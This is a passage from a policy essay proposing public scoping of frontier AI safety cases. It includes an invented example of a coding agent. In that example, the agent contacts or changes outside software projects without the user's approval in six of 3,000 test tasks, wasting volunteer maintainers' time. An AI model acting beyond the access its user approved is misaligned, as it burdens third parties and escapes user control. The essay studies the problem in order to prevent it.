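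Customers would also benefit, because they could test for what the developer left out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for its robots. It concludes that such customers need to build on a safety case for the general model, and that frontier developers don't currently supply one. This step of the procedure requires somebody to compare the record with the finished study, which is as easy for a global model as for a local oil well.

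The last step, reopening the scope, requires someone to notice a change. In the invented Mill Lane permit, monitored wells provided the warning. An AI developer has records of how people use its model, but the harm may show up on computers it cannot see. The developer should accept outside reports as well as set its own triggers for reopening the scope, such as a new tool or permission, a new group of users, a serious incident, or the expiry of a fixed period.

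According to passages quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind already promises to update its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is inadequate. But the company decides whether it has such grounds, and AI can change a lot in a year. Barrett and colleagues add that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes a model safe. They recommend that a safety case state what behaviour would invalidate it.

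### A coding agent with 90 days to release

The following example shows how the steps fit together. Its developer, figures and test results are invented. The developer has built an agent that writes and runs code, and has allowed 90 days to work on its safety case.

| Days | Contesting the scope | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–21 | People send requests | Tests in the draft scope begin |
| 22–28 | The developer answers | Those tests continue |
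| 29–33 | Senders may ask for a review | Those tests continue |
| 34–40 | The reviewer rules, and the scope becomes final | The developer prepares added tests |
| 41–80 | None | The developer runs the added tests |
| 81–90 | None | The developer finishes the safety case and decides on release |

The 21-day window matches ICER's 15 business days. The developer receives 180 submissions, many of them copies of the same few letters, and its staff reduce these to 24 distinct requests. They accept nine and refuse 15. The senders of ten refused requests do not pursue them. The other five requests go to the reviewer, who upholds two, so 11 requests enter the scope in total.

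| Result | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | Test the agent with permission to delete files |
| Refused, not disputed | 10 | Stop developing coding agents |
| Upheld by the reviewer | 2 | Harm to maintainers of outside software |
| Rejected by the reviewer | 3 | Compare the agent with every rival product |

The request about maintainers comes from a volunteer. Most programs rely on free packages of code that other people write and look after, often in their spare time. The draft scope covers damage to the user's own files and deliberate cyberattacks. She writes:

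> Please extend the safety case to cover harm to people who maintain software outside the user's project. When the agent finds a fault in a free package, it may send the maintainers reports and code changes that nobody asked for. Two of us look after a package that hospitals use. In March we received 140 automated reports, of which four were useful. Checking them all took us 31 hours and delayed a security repair. Please measure how often the agent contacts or changes outside projects without the user's approval, and pay some maintainers to judge what it sends. If it does this often, please release it without that ability.

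The developer refuses, arguing that maintainers can ignore unwanted reports and block the accounts that send them. The reviewer disagrees because somebody has to read a report before knowing that it is useless, and the volunteers lack the time to do so. The request meets the published rule because the delayed repair makes serious harm plausible and a test could change what the agent is allowed to do.

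Next, the developer turns it into a claim that a test could show to be false: "During a coding task, the agent does not contact or change an outside project unless the user has approved that action." A claim such as "The agent respects open-source communities" would be too vague to test.

For the test, engineers build a sealed copy of a code-hosting site and give the agent 3,000 tasks in which an outside package contains a fault. They seal the copy because the models that attacked Hugging Face were also being tested, and an agent that reached the real site could harm the volunteers the test is meant to protect. The agent acts without approval in six tasks, or one in 500. If users ran a million such tasks a day, maintainers would receive about 2,000 unapproved reports or changes, so the claim is false.

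The developer adds a separate program that withholds access to outside projects until the user approves. It repeats the 3,000 tasks and sees no unapproved action. This is encouraging, but the true rate may not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is roughly *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so 3,000 clean tasks rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. At a million tasks a day, there could still be 1,000 unapproved actions a day. The safety case therefore has to rest mainly on the program's design, which engineers can inspect, with the test as supporting evidence.

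Approval doesn't solve the whole problem either, because a careless user may approve everything. The developer pays maintainers to judge 200 approved reports, and they consider 130 of them a waste of time. It then adopts this release condition:

> The developer will release the agent only with the blocking program switched on. No account may send more than five reports or changes a day to projects it does not belong to, and any project may opt out. If more than 50 projects complain in one week, the developer will switch off outside contributions within 24 hours and reopen the scope.

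Widening the scope mattered because the analysis changed the conditions of release, and dated documents record how this happened. But the maintainer was lucky to know that coding agents affected her and to be able to quantify the effect, which many people could not do.

### Objections to the procedure

Some critics will worry that a list of what a developer has not tested might show an attacker where to try first, especially in biology or cybersecurity. In the UK reactor process, which has a similar problem, the company answers as fully as it can and explains why it has withheld anything. For AI, Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer say that restricted evidence exists, explain its part in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. A redacted scope might state that the developer tests whether its model can help with biological weapons, without describing the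 tests. Reviewers with security clearance would read the full version and could raise omissions. This answers the critics well if the reviewers, rather than the developer, have the final say on redactions. Most requests, including the maintainer's, don't require secret information.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. Detailed assessment of a UK reactor design normally takes four years, according to *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR*, and no software company would wait that long. In the coding example, settling the scope takes 40 days, but the original tests continue meanwhile, so only the added tests can delay the release. This works with a 90-day timetable but not a 30-day one. A developer with frequent releases could agree a scope for a whole family of models and invite requests only about what has changed, but people would then be commenting before anyone knew what the next model could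 do. A company that skips the procedure would also gain a few weeks on one that follows it, and nothing in the procedure prevents this.

A scope can also become too wide to assess well. Safety cases can already be long, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes of safety-critical industries, and 11 added matters need time from the same testers. The published rule helps by excluding anything that could not change a claim, a safeguard or the decision. The developer can also restrict the model instead of studying everything. If it has no time to test the agent on hospital software, it can block that use until it has done the tests. Restricting the model works well for uses that the developer can separate from the rest, but poorly for gradual effects, such as programmers losing the skill to check code, because only withholding the model would prevent them.

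Organised groups or rivals might capture the procedure. *Analysis of Stakeholder Engagement in the Public Comments* (2020) found that drug manufacturers were the most involved commenters on ICER's draft reports, and the PIPC analysis found that ICER incorporated patient advocates' comments less often. Those comments were on drafts of the evidence rather than on scopes, but there is little reason to expect scoping to differ. A rival developer could try to delay a launch by submitting dozens of requests.

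The closing date and the short review limit how much delay anyone can cause. Senders must declare their funding, and the reviewer judges each request by the rule, however many people sign it. If a rival's request is correct, the developer should study the matter anyway. These are adequate answers to sabotage, but they do less about unequal expertise, since a company can hire specialists for a month while a volunteer writes her request after work. Grants reduce that gap but are unlikely to close it.

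The objection that a general-purpose model has no identifiable affected public is harder to answer. The people who wrote about the UK HPR1000's site knew that the reactor was proposed for Essex. Nobody gets that kind of warning about a general-purpose model. Inviting participation by domain can reach people such as software maintainers, who have organisations and can see the agent's work arriving, but it doesn't reach a bank customer whose account will fail because of code that an agent wrote for a supplier to one of the bank's suppliers. The reviewer could raise such cases on her behalf, and she could ask to reopen the scope once she has been harmed. Both replies are weak, because the first depends on somebody else thinking of her and the second comes too late to prevent the harm.

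Finally, the procedure has no legal force. Metcalf and colleagues argue that talk of accountability is not meaningful if affected people have no formal way to demand changes to a system. A voluntary procedure gives them one only until the company abandons it. The developer could write the procedure into its safety framework, which it would then have to follow under SB 53. But affected people could not enforce that themselves, and the developer can amend its framework, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion. A contract that lets the reviewer publish every ruling would at least let the public see if the developer backed out. This reply is also weak, and only a legislature or regulator could fix that, by requiring the procedure and letting affected people enforce it. A voluntary trial would still be useful because it would show lawmakers which steps are worth requiring.

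### Signs that the procedure is not working

The UK regulators spent substantial resources on their consultation, but Icarus Collective found it hard to quantify what they had gained from it. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding at the start what would count as failure and publishing a register of every request, answer, test and result.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | How to check |
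|---|---|---|
| The developer never accepts a request | It had fixed the scope before asking | Give a sample of refusals to a second reviewer |
| Matters enter the scope but nobody tests them | The developer agreed in order to end the argument | Compare the final scope with the test results |
| Every added test passes first time | The tests are too easy | Ask what result would have counted as a failure |
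| Most requests fall outside the procedure | The notice is unclear, or people's main worries have nowhere to go | Read the rejected requests for common themes |
| The same few groups send nearly everything | Notices and grants reach nobody else | Ask groups that stayed silent whether they had heard |
| The reviewer never overrules the developer, or the developer ignores the rulings | The reviewer lacks independence or power | Publish the contract and the action taken on each ruling |
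| Answers arrive after testing has finished | The developer treats requests as correspondence | Compare the dates |

A sign that appears in one release can have an innocent explanation. A model may attract no good requests because its draft scope was excellent, and a safe product should pass most of its tests. An innocent explanation is less plausible when the same sign appears over five or six releases.

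The reviewer could also test the procedure before the comment period. She could take a harm that happened with an earlier model, remove the identifying details and have someone submit it as an ordinary request. If the developer refuses the request, either the rule is too narrow or the staff are applying it badly.

Real incidents are a harsher test of the procedure. After each serious incident, the developer should search the register for an earlier request that described the harm. If there was none, the notices may have missed the people who knew about the risk. If the developer had refused such a request, it should publish the refusal with the incident report and review every other request it refused for the same reason.
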